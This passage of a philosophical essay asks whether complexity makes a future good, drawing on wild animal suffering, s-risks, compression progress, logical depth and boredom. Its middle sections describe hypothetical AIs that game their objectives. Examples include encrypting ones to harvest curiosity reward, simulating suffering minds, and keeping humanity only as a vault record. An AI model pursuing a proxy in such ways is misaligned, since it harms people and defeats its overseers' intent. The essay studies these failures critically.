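The sufficiency claim is doubtful even if the overall balance stays unknown. Ng found that in a standard model of competing species, birth rates don't affect the sizes of the populations once they settle down. In one of his examples, an animal that grows up to breed has a life worth 2 and one that dies young has a life worth −1. With these values, if two offspring survive, the family's total is $2 \times 2 - 8 = -4$ for a pair that has ten and $2 \times 2 - 2 = 2$ for a pair that has four. Two lakes could therefore hold the same species of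 fish in the same adult numbers, and get the same diversity score from an ecologist who counted only adults, even though life was bad on balance in one and good in the other.

Some people would deny that even the second lake is good. Horta (2015), in *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, observes that on several moral theories, the distribution of happiness matters as well as the amount. On such a view, the pleasures of the adult fish might not make up for the lives of the young, which contain little except the pain of dying. Someone who accepts this can reject the sufficiency claim without settling the argument about totals.

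### Whether the richness is worth the suffering

The philosopher Holmes Rolston had already defended a much more favourable view of nature in *Disvalues in Nature* (1992). He admits that being eaten by a tiger is bad for a monkey, but argues that the tiger gains what the monkey loses. Predation also drove the evolution of fast legs, keen eyes and quick brains in predators and prey. He concludes that "a world without bloodshed would be poorer too", partly because it would never have produced human beings.

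Rolston is more critical of parasites, which he says often do obvious harm. But he argues that natural selection tends to make them less harmful over time, since a parasite that kills its hosts too readily may die out with them. He also grants that some losses achieve nothing, as when a running elk steps on a thrush's nest and crushes the young without gaining anything. He accepts such accidents as part of any world with freedom and adventure in it.

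*Religion in Rolston's Environmental Ethics* compares Rolston's argument to a theodicy, an attempt to explain why a good God would allow evil. The theologian Christopher Southgate shares much of Rolston's picture of nature. But Rolston (2018) reports in *Redeeming a Cruciform Nature* that Southgate finds the argument too uncaring toward the individuals that suffer.

Horta replies to Rolston and others who put ecosystems before individual animals. He says that ecosystems have no experiences, so nothing can be good or bad for them in the way that matters. He adds that hardly anyone applies the view consistently, since humans alter ecosystems more than any other animal does, yet these philosophers don't recommend killing people to protect ecosystems. This second point shows that they treat human lives as special, but not that ecosystems have no value. Horta replies to more moderate opponents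 that even if ecosystems have some value, the suffering of trillions of animals must outweigh it at some point.

Rolston's strongest point is that brains could perhaps have evolved only through a long struggle between predators and prey. But that is no reason to continue the struggle once brains exist. People planning a future on other planets could fill it with gardens, libraries and herbivores that live to old age, so they could not claim that the wasps were necessary. The achievements he stresses are also mostly capacities of minds, such as sentience, perception and thought. If these matter because of the lives they make possible, his argument depends on how those lives go, and an ecosystem's complexity is valuable mainly for what it has led to.

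### Futures that contain more suffering than Earth ever has

Writers on the long-term future use *s-risk* to mean a risk of severe suffering on a scale far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, 2016) argues that people who care about the future should try to prevent such outcomes, and not only human extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, 2017) discusses how a superintelligent AI might cause these outcomes or help prevent them.

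Settlers could create complex worlds full of suffering by spreading wildlife. They might seed other planets with life because they love nature, or run detailed simulations of whole ecosystems. A thousand living planets with unrelated histories would be very complex by almost any measure. A thousand times as many hatchlings would also die, unless the settlers changed how the animals reproduced. Brian Tomasik, who has written about suffering in nature and in computers since the 2000s, considers this a serious danger.

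Simulations of people could also be complex worlds full of suffering. An AI trying to understand how societies behave might run millions of simulations detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of minds inside a computer *mind crime*. A faithful simulation of the fourteenth century would be about as complex as the real one, and the people in it would suffer from the plague. If the AI wanted to cover many possible histories, it would vary the simulations, which would make the collection more diverse.

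Tomasik also writes about *suffering subroutines*, which are parts of a large computation that might be able to suffer. For example, a planning system might divide a problem among billions of small learning programs and penalise each one whenever it failed. Somebody who saw only the result, perhaps a magnificent proof, could not tell whether any of the programs had suffered.

A negative reward in a program is not enough to show that anything is suffering. If a learner always gets the same number of rewards, adding 100 to each can make them all positive without changing which behaviour earns the most. So the sign of a reward can't make an experience good or bad, at least not by itself. This makes the example less certain, but programs with only positive rewards could be suffering too.

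Tomasik has also argued that an AI whose goals are close to human values could do more harm than one whose goals are entirely different. An AI designed to make paperclips would have little use for conscious beings. But if its goal were a populated, varied and eventful civilization, based on a slightly mistaken idea of a good life, it would create a great many conscious beings. That world would also be far more complex than one full of paperclips.

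Serious concern about suffering in machines now extends beyond writers on the far future. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas (2025) warn that developers could create large numbers of conscious systems and cause them to suffer. They recommend that organisations try to develop conscious AI only if doing so contributes significantly to understanding AI consciousness and preventing harm, and only with effective safeguards against suffering.

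None of this work establishes how likely such futures are, but they need only be possible to refute the sufficiency claim, as with Bostrom's society in which nobody is conscious. They also help answer a possible objection to his example. If any civilization so complex would have to be conscious, as a defender of the claim may insist, then every sufficiently complex galaxy is full of beings who can suffer, and the defender still has to show that they don't.

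### The same agony, uniform or varied

To test the contribution claim, imagine two worlds that differ only in complexity, each with a million inhabitants. Everyone in both worlds suffers equally intense agony for the same length of time, and nothing else in either world has any value. In the first world, everyone feels the same burning pain. In the second, each person feels a different kind of pain, such as burning, suffocation or cramps. The effective number of kinds of experience is 1 in the first world and 1,000,000 in the second. If more complexity makes any future better, other things equal, then the second world is better.

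The pain has to differ between people and not within each life. Someone whose pain keeps changing may never get used to it, or may find each change a relief, and either would change how much she suffers. Here each victim has only her own pain and knows nothing about anyone else's.

Ng would presumably say the two worlds are equally bad. He thinks differences between kinds of feeling matter only through things like intensity, duration and effects. If admiring a view and drinking a cup of tea were equal in all these respects, he says, he wouldn't mind which he had. If he is right about pains too, the contribution claim is false.

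Not everyone accepts his theory of feelings, but even without it, the variety of suffering in this world benefits nobody. No victim is better off because strangers are suffering in other ways, and there are no outside observers to find the variety interesting.

Some people suspect that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience that occurs in two places. If so, a million identical agonies would amount to one, and the first world would contain much less suffering than the second. Bostrom argues in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that two such brains have two experiences. Giving the people in the first world slightly different memories and surroundings, while keeping the pain the same, avoids the dispute.

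A defender of complexity could accept that the varied world is better. Kelly's theory implies this, as long as the torments follow from some unifying rule, because on that theory only richness has value. Vidal and Delahaye would want logical depth and not just a long list of pains, but the torments could form a pattern as deep as they liked. The defender may add that the difference is tiny and that people have no reliable intuitions about such strange worlds.

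He might also point out that a world of grief, remorse and unrequited love seems less bleak than one with a million toothaches, even if the pain is equally intense. It does, but grief requires love, and remorse requires a conscience. If love and conscience are good in themselves, as they may be, the two worlds differ in more than variety. A fairer comparison would replace the grief, remorse and unrequited love with nausea, itching and earache, and that world doesn't seem much less bleak than the one with the toothaches.

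Suppose the defender accepts that variety adds some value, however little, even to a world full of suffering. If enough small amounts of it can add up to outweigh some pain, then one should be willing to make one more person suffer for a large enough gain in variety. An optimiser that hurts people to raise its score would be following the same reasoning. The defender can avoid this by saying that variety only breaks ties between worlds with equal suffering. The contribution claim would then be true but would almost never matter, since real choices hardly ever involve exact ties.

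A more natural reply is to limit the claim to good lives. On this view, variety among friendships or pieces of music may add value, but variety among torments adds none. Most people who praise complexity probably have this in mind, because their examples are rainforests and paintings. But limiting the claim means giving up the idea that complexity is good wherever it occurs. Anyone who uses the limited claim must first show, from other premises, that the lives in question are good. They must also apply it to each life or experience separately, because most worlds contain both good and bad ones. In the lake with ten offspring per pair, the limited claim might apply to the different ways the adults flourish but not to the different ways the young die.

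The remaining reply is that variety makes good things better and bad things worse. If ten different joys are better than the same joy ten times, perhaps ten different torments are worse than the same torment ten times. A torturer who invents a new method for every victim does seem worse than one who always uses the same device, but that is because of the thought he puts into cruelty, which is a fact about the torturer. With disease, there may be nobody to blame. A million patients with a million different diseases are worse off than a million with the same disease, because one cure could help everyone in the second group. If none of the diseases can be cured, it is much less clear that the variety makes things worse.

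Anyone who accepts the magnifying view must reject the contribution claim outright, because on that view adding complexity to a world of torment would do harm. Those who limit the claim to good lives must also reject it as originally stated, because they hold that varied torment is no better than uniform torment.

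## Testing the claim by imagining the measure maximised

A future can be very complex without being good, for example if it is full of torment or has nobody in it. A defender may reply that nobody would set out to build such a future. We can test this reply by imagining a very capable machine whose only goal was to maximise the measure, and asking what it would build.

Yudkowsky often uses this test. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of a talk he gave at Stanford in 2016, describes a machine whose goal is to produce smiles. It gets smiles by making the people around it happy while it can do little else, but once it can do almost anything, it may fill the galaxies within reach with tiny molecular smiley faces. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky hypothesises more generally that for most goals people might try to formalise, the highest-scoring outcome is one they would find extreme and weird.

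A simple example shows how people could miss the problem. Suppose every civilization ever observed scores 10 points per unit of resources, and 9 of those points come from things that matter. Anyone comparing these civilizations would find that the score tracks value almost perfectly. Suppose also that a pointless machine, which nobody has ever built, would score 1,000 points per unit. An optimiser would use all its resources on the machine, and nobody could have predicted this by studying the civilizations.

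### Schmidhuber's compression progress

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes a measure of interestingness that avoids an obvious fault of entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, which both give noise top marks. He describes an agent that works in four steps:

1. It stores everything it has ever observed and done.
2. It spends some of its computing time looking for regularities that let it describe this history in fewer bits.
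3. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. It learns to choose the actions that it expects to bring the most reward of this kind.

Let $C(p, h)$ be the cost in bits of encoding a history $h$ with a compression program $p$. If the agent improves its program from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$, its reward is

$$C(p_t, h_{t+1}) - C(p_{t+1}, h_{t+1})$$

Both terms cover the same history, so the agent gets no reward just for taking in more data. A dark room is boring because the agent can soon predict everything in it and has nothing left to learn. A screen of white noise is also boring, because the agent can never learn to predict it. Newton's law of gravity, by contrast, takes very little space to write down and shortens the description of every falling apple.

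Schmidhuber calls a thing beautiful to an observer who can describe it briefly, and interesting for as long as the observer's description keeps getting shorter. That is why a song becomes dull after ten plays in a row, though it is still just as beautiful. He deliberately leaves out other pleasures, such as a hot bath on a cold day or a tune that reminds someone of a first kiss.

Schmidhuber presented the theory at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in October 2009. By Yudkowsky's account, he offered compression progress as the only goal an AI would need. He may have claimed less. The New Atlantis's live blog of the talk (2009) describes a theory of curiosity, art and jokes, and the 2008 paper says that the real goal of many agents is to solve problems set from outside. This section considers the stronger proposal, regardless of who holds it.

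### Encrypted ones

Yudkowsky replied from the audience that something else would maximise this goal. The AI could build a device that encrypts a stream of ones with a secret key and shows the AI the result, which looks like noise. When the device then reveals the key, the AI can describe what seemed to be a huge random string as "all ones". The AI gets an enormous reward, and the device picks a new key.

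This is close to the maximum reward. If the AI's sensors take in $b$ bits per second for $T$ seconds, it can't save more bits than it received, so its total reward can't be more than about $bT$. If each 256-bit key unlocks a billion bits, the AI saves all but a few hundred bits in every billion, more than 99.9999 percent of the limit. It could hardly get more reward by doing science, and would usually get much less, because the world contains real noise and its laws are hard to find.

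The AI may even know in advance that every message consists of ones. It learns nothing from each billion bits except a key that it will never use again.

A defender might say that a clever enough AI would not be fooled, because it could find the key for itself. *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) examines this with a similar example from Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a seed of $n$ bits into $2^n$ bits that look random, so a 30-bit seed produces about a billion bits. An agent that can't see the pattern has to store all of them, but one that learns the seed needs only about 30 bits plus the short generator program.

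Whether this counts as progress depends on how the agent treats computing time. If the agent ignores it, learning the seed saves almost nothing, because the agent could instead store the beginning of the sequence and a short program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces that beginning. If the agent adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the running time, learning the seed saves at most about $\log_2 n$ bits, or five bits for the 30-bit seed.

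So the objection disappears for an agent with unlimited time, but Looks says the principle is meant for agents with limited time. A laptop can try a billion seeds, but no computer, even one built from a whole galaxy, could try all $2^{256}$ keys of the encryption device. The AI would need a flaw in the cipher, and an AI that wanted the reward would choose a cipher without one.

Looks's remedy is to weight compression progress by how much the data matter, so that progress on books or human faces counts and progress on a pseudorandom sequence does not. This gets rid of the device, but whoever sets the weights must already know what is worth understanding. Even then, the measure rewards an agent only for understanding people, and an agent that gives weight to faces might learn as much from frightened ones as from happy ones.

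Looks also doubts that the theory fully describes what people enjoy. People tend to discount future rewards hyperbolically, so that a reward of size $r$ after a delay of $t$ days feels worth about $r/(1+t)$. Someone offered 10 points now or 15 in two days compares 10 with 5 and takes the 10. If both options are ten days further off, she compares 0.91 with 1.15 and prefers to wait, but once the 10 points are available she changes her mind and takes them. Left to choose her own path through a painting, she would take the quick insights and miss the larger ones. Looks suggests that people therefore prefer works that control the pace for them. This is a reason to doubt that human interest is simply a wish for as much compression progress as possible, though the objection doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't discount in this way.

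### Depth relative to human history

In 2014, just after hearing Bostrom lecture in Berkeley, a LessWrong contributor looked for a goal that would be safe to give to what he called a supercontroller, a machine arbitrarily good at whatever it optimises. He proposed using logical depth, a measure based on computing time, but calculating it relative to human history. This was meant to tie the machine to humanity without having to define human values.

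Let $u$ be a description of the universe at some future time and $h$ a description of humanity up to the present. $D(u)$ is the depth of $u$, and $D(u/h)$ is the depth of $u$ for a computer that already has $h$ to work from. His first formula was

$$f(u) = \frac{D(u/h)}{D(u)}$$

He thought the top of the fraction would reward computation that builds on human history and the bottom would penalise computation that ignores it.

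Other readers soon came up with terrible futures that might score well. The machine could overwrite people with a program for solving logic puzzles. It could keep human brains but make their neurons encode how long various programs run before they halt. It could use people as the parts of a giant computer, each mechanically following rules. One reader imagined that people think hardest when in pain, in which case the machine would create many people and torture them.

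The proposer answered that the puzzle-solver and the human computer would add to $D(u)$, the denominator, and so lower the score. He contrasted them with a world where everyone makes ever more elaborate art about the human condition. But if a puzzle-solver does not depend on human history, it takes as long to compute with $h$ as without it. The numerator then rises along with the denominator, and the ratio approaches 1, its highest value. A future that continues human history is quicker to compute from $h$, so it gets a lower score.

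To his credit, he came to suspect that his mathematics was wrong, said so several times, and tried another fraction before he settled on

$$g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h)$$

He said this was like the opposite of his original proposal. It measures how much computing time human history saves. The table gives both scores for three made-up futures, with the depth of human history set at 100.

| Future | $D(u)$ | $D(u/h)$ | First formula | Revised formula |
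|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Humanity continues** | 150 | 50 | 0.33 | 100 |
| **Self-copying machines erase all trace of humanity** | 150 | 150 | 1 | 0 |
| **Everyone is dead, but a perfect record survives** | 100 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | About 100 |

The revised formula puts the first two futures in the right order, but it has a ceiling. A computer can always work out human history first and then continue from there, so, roughly,

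$$D(u) \leq D(h) + D(u/h)$$

and therefore $g(u) \leq D(h)$. (The proposer used much the same inequality himself. It ignores some technicalities about which programs count as nearly the shortest, but it should hold at least for futures that preserve a full record of $h$.) A record in a vault reaches the ceiling, because it is as deep as human history and takes almost no time to copy from $h$. A thriving civilization can only tie with it.

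One reader had already described almost this future, in which robots scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a secure building and kill all the people. The proposer thought this would still count as keeping humanity in existence and compared it to freezing patients until medicine can cure them, but the formula does not require the machine to revive anyone.

He also retreated to the narrower claim that his function would prevent extinction, and left making the future pleasant to some other function. This concedes the case of the tortured thinkers, since a civilization in agony can still continue human history. The vault is a problem even for the narrower claim, unless one thinks that people survive as long as their records do.

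Another reader pointed out that most of the difficulty lay in defining $h$, which the proposer wanted to include DNA, brains, culture and anything else that might be valuable. If programmers could write all that down, the reader asked, why not simply tell the machine to preserve it? The proposer thought it was easier to describe everything that *might* matter than to decide what does. He may be right, but a description that includes everything doesn't distinguish a cathedral from a plague, and his formula gives the machine no way to tell which one people would want more of.

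Vidal and Delahaye's ethics, which is simply to increase logical depth, fares even worse on this test. A machine that maximised depth alone would have no reason to keep human history if endless hashing produced depth faster.

### Musk's curious AI

In July 2023 Elon Musk gave a much less formal version of the idea when he described his plans for his new AI company, xAI. He wanted an AI that was "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking", and he thought it would favour humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars", he said. He preferred this to programming morality into a machine, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use.

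The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He found the plan appealing and agreed that it is creepy to build one culture's morality into an AI. But many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he wrote, and the flies rarely fare well. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Even if it began by studying happy people, it would eventually know what happens to them and move on to something else, just as scientists have built colonies of contented rats and then gone back to timing how long rats swim before they drown.

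Alexander's main point is serious, although some of his scenarios are partly jokes, such as the AI that grows a trillion human fingers because fingerprints are the least predictable thing about people. Musk compared Earth with Mars, two worlds that already exist. A maximally curious AI would compare Earth as it is with everything it could make out of Earth, including simulations, particle accelerators and new species of intelligent lizard. It could find a particle accelerator more interesting than people, even if it found people much more interesting than Mars.

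Curiosity gives an AI one reason to be careful. Life on Earth took billions of years to develop, and anyone who destroyed it before studying it would lose information that might be impossible to recover. This is a decent argument against destroying humanity immediately, but a much weaker one for keeping eight billion people in comfort. A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate most percentages to within about 3 points, and a sample of a million to within about a tenth of a point. If the AI wanted to know about each individual, it could scan everyone and keep the scans, which again leads to the vault.

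Alexander's second objection was that nobody knows how to make an AI maximally curious. Developers train an AI by rewarding some behaviour and punishing other behaviour, and many different goals fit the same rewards. An AI that explores ruined cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune may look curious when its actual goal is to know the position of every atom in the solar system. If it gained enough power, it might empty the solar system so that there were no positions left to learn.

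Astral Codex Ten argues that it is safer to build AIs that follow orders. Musk could order such an AI to be curious and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to stop. An obedient AI is only as safe as the person who gives the orders, but that person can at least notice when pursuing the measure has gone wrong.

### What happened when engineers rewarded novelty

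Engineers have built small versions of such agents. One simple method rewards an agent whenever it fails to predict what it sees next, on the theory that surprises are worth exploring. In *Position*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) explain what researchers call the noisy-TV problem with this method. A television that shows static is always unpredictable, so the agent gets stuck watching it and learns nothing.

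In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues tried this in a simulated maze. They put a television on a wall and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Curious agents learned to find the way out much more slowly when the television was there. The agents were far from superintelligent, and one source of surprise better than the maze was enough to slow their learning.

Rewarding an agent for *progress* in prediction keeps it from getting stuck in front of television static, because it can't get better at predicting static. But the agent could get just as stuck in front of a television that showed encrypted pictures and then displayed the key.

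Progress also has a practical drawback. An agent can measure how much it learned from something only afterwards, but it has to decide beforehand where to direct its effort. Some recent systems for open-ended learning, in which an AI keeps setting itself new tasks, therefore use an outside source to choose tasks. The 2023 OMNI framework uses a large language model to pick tasks that a human would find interesting. Because the model was trained on so much human writing, it reflects much of what people consider new and worthwhile. According to Herrmann and Schmidhuber, such systems can explore a nearly infinite range of tasks while avoiding dull and repetitive ones.

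This is close to what Looks recommended. The formal measure was not enough, so the engineers used human judgement to supply the weights.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber regard OMNI as a stopgap. What teaches a human something may not teach a machine anything, since the two learn differently and know different things. They want machines that can judge for themselves how much they can still learn from a given source, including in fields where human intuition is no help. That makes sense if the aim is to keep a machine learning. But it is a problem for anyone who hopes that a machine's curiosity will protect people, because that protection depends on the machine finding interesting what humans find interesting.

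Their later work also gives some support to Alexander's worry that an AI would lose interest in people. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) prove that, under their assumptions, the progress an agent should expect from a source depends exponentially on how recently that source last produced a breakthrough. They report that experiments on three very different kinds of universal computer confirm their theory. An agent that followed this rule would soon give up on anything that had stopped surprising it. The rule is sensible for choosing a research topic, but it would be frightening if an AI used it to decide whether to keep a species.

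### Letting a measure guide without maximising it

The natural defence is that people can use a measure without trying to maximise it. A doctor who tells an underweight patient to gain ten kilos doesn't have to believe that more weight is always better. An ecologist can use the number of species in a forest to notice that the forest is dying, without wanting to pack as many species as possible into every hectare. Schmidhuber's own agents are supposed to have goals besides curiosity. Perhaps people could similarly treat complexity as one sign among several that a future is going well.

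That is a reasonable way to use complexity, but it gives up the claim that complexity is sufficient. The doctor knows when to stop because her idea of health doesn't come from the scales. Someone who wants more complexity, but not a galaxy of machines that encrypt ones, must have some idea of what the machines would displace.

The defence also works best for futures much like the present, where people can check the measure against their own judgement. They have no experience of comparing galactic civilizations. A measure that works for forests and cities could fail when far more capable agents begin to act on it, just as the smile-maximising machine passed every test until it became powerful.

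A defender of the contribution claim has a better reply. A powerful machine that cared only about friendship would probably build a horrible universe too, with no art or science and nobody ever alone. Few people would conclude from this that friendship has no value for its own sake. Most would say that it is one good among many, and that a machine should not sacrifice all the others for it. The same could be true of complexity. The contribution claim is only that more complexity is better *other things equal*, and in these scenarios they are not equal, because the machine sacrifices other goods for complexity.

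A universe with too much friendship would still have friends in it, so someone who loved friendship would find something she had wanted there, whereas someone who loved complexity would find nothing she had wanted in the machines with their streams of ones. If she replies that she meant something else by complexity, and it involves books, faces or people enjoying themselves, she is like the man who recommended complexity to Yudkowsky because he expected it to bring love.

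## What variety adds when lives are already good

Many people feel that a future in which everyone is conscious, nobody suffers, and every life is wonderful would still be missing something if all the lives were the same. The argument from the complexity of value to the goodness of complexity was a bad way to express this feeling, but the feeling could still be right. The feeling is also the best remaining reason to believe the necessity claim, that no future can be very good unless it is complex.

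In *complexity based moral values*, Dmytry took feelings of this kind as a sign that moral intuitions track complexity. One commenter answered that people instead want each other to be happy for specific reasons. If so, a woman who wants her grandchildren to have music, friends, mathematics and the sea will get a varied world if her wish comes true, even though she never wished for variety. Another commenter asked Dmytry whether he would take a pill that made his happiness depend on a hash function far more complex than his present tastes. Dmytry answered that hash functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and that a life spent happily breaking codes would be quite respectable. It would, but someone who took the pill would just be happy whenever the hash came out right, without gaining the understanding that a codebreaker does.

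Most of the variety in a good future could be a by-product of other things people want, which leaves open whether variety adds any value of its own.

### Who loses if everyone is the same

A classical utilitarian, who thinks an outcome is as good as the total happiness in it, would say that a world of identical blissful lives loses nothing by lacking variety. Her best argument is that the repetition makes no one worse off. Each inhabitant falls in love for the first time, and it feels no less wonderful because a million others are doing so in exactly the same way on other planets. A visitor might get bored by the tenth planet, but no one in this world travels between them. If the inhabitants knew about the repetition and were less happy because of it, she would count that as a loss.

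She can also explain why people feel that something is missing. Anyone who imagines this world has to look at it from outside, as a visitor would. Variety is also nearly always useful in ordinary life, because people have different tastes, tire of things and learn from neighbours who live differently.

The LessWrong post *God Mode is Boring* tries to show that people care about more than happiness by comparing two imaginary worlds. In the Pod, 100,000 monks sit in the deepest meditative bliss forever. In Galactic Westeros, trillions of people live among intrigue, love, war, great art and slavery, and the average life is barely worth living. The post claims that most people would prefer Galactic Westeros to exist, though they might not choose to live there.

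This comparison changes too many things at once. If a monk's life is worth 100 units and the average life in Westeros is worth 0.01, the 100,000 monks have 10 million units between them and a trillion people in Westeros have 10 billion, so a utilitarian would choose Westeros too. People who want a world to exist but would not live in it may also be judging it as an audience would. The post concedes that interestingness is a luxury good, since a person in a torture chamber only wants to get out.

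The post also offers a new explanation of why Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion seems repugnant. The conclusion is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Parfit's huge population has only "muzak and potatoes", and the post attributes the repugnance to this monotony rather than to the low quality of the lives. A fairer test would give everyone a *different* life barely worth living, so that one person has muzak and potatoes and the next has polkas and turnips. Most people would probably still prefer the small population.

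### Boredom and the 162,329th table leg

The utilitarian's answer depends on happiness being all that makes a life go well, which Yudkowsky disputes. His *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would do the most damage to the future. He thinks some repetition is fine, since nobody should get bored with breathing or with changing their mind when they see new evidence. Between these extremes, he thinks people want a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake. Playing one level of a video game forever would be dreadful, even if the pixels were slightly recoloured each time.

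Yudkowsky's *Complex Novelty* (2008) argues that an activity counts as new only if it teaches a person something she didn't know. It opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* about Peer, who lives inside a computer and has software that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written over 300 comic operas and proved new results in group theory. Now he carves table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and finds the work completely satisfying. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the latest leg taught Peer nothing that the others hadn't.

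If novelty has to involve learning something, people can use it up. Someone who solves her first Rubik's Cube learns that a sequence of moves can swap a few pieces and leave the rest in place, and she can't learn that again from a bigger cube. Smarter people learn faster, so they run out of things to learn sooner. Yudkowsky answers that a better mind can also understand problems that used to be out of reach, which is why humans have more kinds of fun than chimpanzees. A mind of size $N$ can represent about $2^N$ problems. He thinks nobody could get through all the ones worth solving, even if their number grew only like $N^2$. If $N$ were a million, there would be a trillion such problems, and solving one a minute would take nearly two million years.

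One commenter couldn't see how solving another arbitrary mathematical problem was better than carving another table leg. This is a good objection, because a lesson can be new without being worth learning. Others pointed out that many people love bowling or have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Interest can also recover, so someone who eats strawberries every six months need not enjoy them less each time.

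Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, considers a "solved world" in which technology does everything and nobody's efforts are needed any more. He distinguishes interestingness from enjoyment. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* quotes, he allows that a person might exhaust the interestingness of Shakespeare after a few decades of study. But the 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as valuable as the ones before it. (The number is one more than Peer's total, presumably on purpose, and comes to about two cups a day.)

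Bostrom also predicts that objective interestingness will probably peak around the arrival of superintelligence, stay high for perhaps a decade, and then gradually fall far below its level in even the more stagnant periods of human history. By then, people may already have made the most important discoveries. If a future had to stay interesting in this sense to be very good, a solved world would soon stop being very good, which is hard to believe if its people went on living happily among their friends for a million years.

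Yudkowsky's strongest example for the value of variety is the mind in *Value is Fragile* that lacks boredom and replays one excellent experience forever. Most people would much rather live through a century than spend it replaying their best afternoon. *Against Against Boredom* suggests this is because removing boredom would serve people's feelings and not their well-being. But a person who lives through the century also gets friendships, knowledge and work that builds on earlier work, so the comparison doesn't isolate variety. A better comparison is between the replayed afternoon and a century of different, equally pleasant but unconnected afternoons, in which the person never learns anything or gets to know anyone. The varied century still seems better, though not by nearly as much. Much of what people miss in the replay is development, which requires variety but isn't the same thing.

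### A million copies of a good life

Even if every life is full of novelty, a future could contain the same life many times. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Dai considers how much the extra copies matter. In his example, humanity lives in a simulation that runs as 100 identical, synchronised copies on separate machines. The organisation that maintains them is nearly out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one, or take a bet with a 1 percent chance of keeping all 100 and a 99 percent chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way, so someone who just adds up lives should be indifferent. Dai would keep one copy for certain, and he guesses most people would too.

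Some people may agree with him because they think identical brains share a single experience. In *One Self*, Zuboff (1990) imagines a man and his duplicate exchanging their bodies bit by bit. The man doesn't seem to have changed places with his duplicate at any stage, yet at the end he seems to have done so. Zuboff concludes that one person occupies both places. Bostrom replies in *Quantity of experience* that there are two streams of experience throughout. If identical brains shared one, he says, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it first entered a state found nowhere else, and stop again at 10:34.

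Bostrom is probably right about this, but two identical experiences could still be worth less than twice as much as one. The table shows what a million copies of a life would be worth under several rules, if the first copy is worth 1. A million different lives, each as good as the copied life, would be worth 1,000,000 under every rule.

| Rule for copies | Worth of a million copies | Copies needed to match a million different lives |
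|---|---|---|
| **Every copy counts in full** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| **Total is the square root of the number** | 1,000 | A trillion |
| **The $n$th copy is worth $1/n$** | About 14.4 | About $10^{434{,}294}$ |
| **Each copy is worth half the one before** | Just under 2 | No number is enough |
| **Only the first copy counts** | 1 | No number is enough |

Dmytry's theory gives a reason to discount copies. The complexity of two things together is roughly

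$$K(a,b) \approx K(a) + K(b \mid a)$$

where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $b$ when it already has $a$. If two people have little in common, their complexities nearly add up. If $b$ is a copy of $a$, the last term is almost zero. Dmytry thought moral intuitions diverge from simple addition in much the same way. But ordinary people have a great deal in common, so this rule would also make a villager worth less than a hermit, because so many of her neighbours live as she does.

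One of Dai's readers argued that two copies of a book aren't twice as important as one. That is true of books because a reader seldom needs a second copy. But the people in a world of copies are more like the readers, each reading the book for the first time.

The same reader imagined nine copies of Bob and one Alice, and supposed that eight of the ten must die. He thought anyone would kill eight Bobs, and that this shows people value complexity for its own sake. But people might make that choice only because they think Bob survives as long as one copy does, whereas Alice would be gone. A better question is whether to create ten Bobs or nine Bobs and an Alice, since nobody dies. Many people would still create Alice, but the choice feels much less urgent.

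Dmytry referred his readers to an older post in which Dai compares boredom with people's failure to care more when more lives are at stake. Hardly anyone would pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times, or to save 100 strangers instead of one. Yudkowsky treasures boredom but wants to correct the failure to care more about more lives. Dai warns that an argument for counting every stranger in full should not apply equally well to repeat viewings of a film. One argument that meets this condition is that the same viewer watches the film each time, while each stranger has only one life to lose. Each copy of a person also has only one life, so the argument is a reason to count copies in full.

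Discounting copies has strange consequences in a large universe. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, and points out that if it is, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already. He uses this to argue against the idea of shared experiences, but it is an equally strong objection to the rule that only the first copy counts. Under that rule, any new life would have no value because it would be a copy.

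Discounting repetition is harder to defend when lives include suffering. Suppose a life contains joys worth 1,000 and pains worth −1. If repeated joys count only once but repeated pains count in full, then 1,001 copies of this excellent life are worse than nothing. If repeated pains also count only once, torturing a million copies of a person is hardly worse than torturing one. A defender could apply the discount to whole lives, and only to good ones, but should explain why duplication makes a life matter less only when that life is good.

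He must also say which lives count as the same. If any difference is enough, painting every copy's front door a different colour would solve the problem. But if only important differences count, there may be too few of them to make every life different. A hundred yes-or-no features allow about $10^{30}$ kinds of life, but thirty allow only about a billion, fewer than the number of people alive today. The review *Deep Utopia* (2024), on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Bostrom's book spends many pages on whether long lives and astronomical populations will use up the opportunities to be interesting, and that reading them convinced the reviewer that he himself was confused.

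### Moore's organic unities

Moore's principle of organic unities, that a whole need not be worth the sum of its parts, offers a way to value variety without discounting anyone. His sum for the admired landscape extends to a whole $W$ with any number of parts, worth $v_1, \ldots, v_n$:

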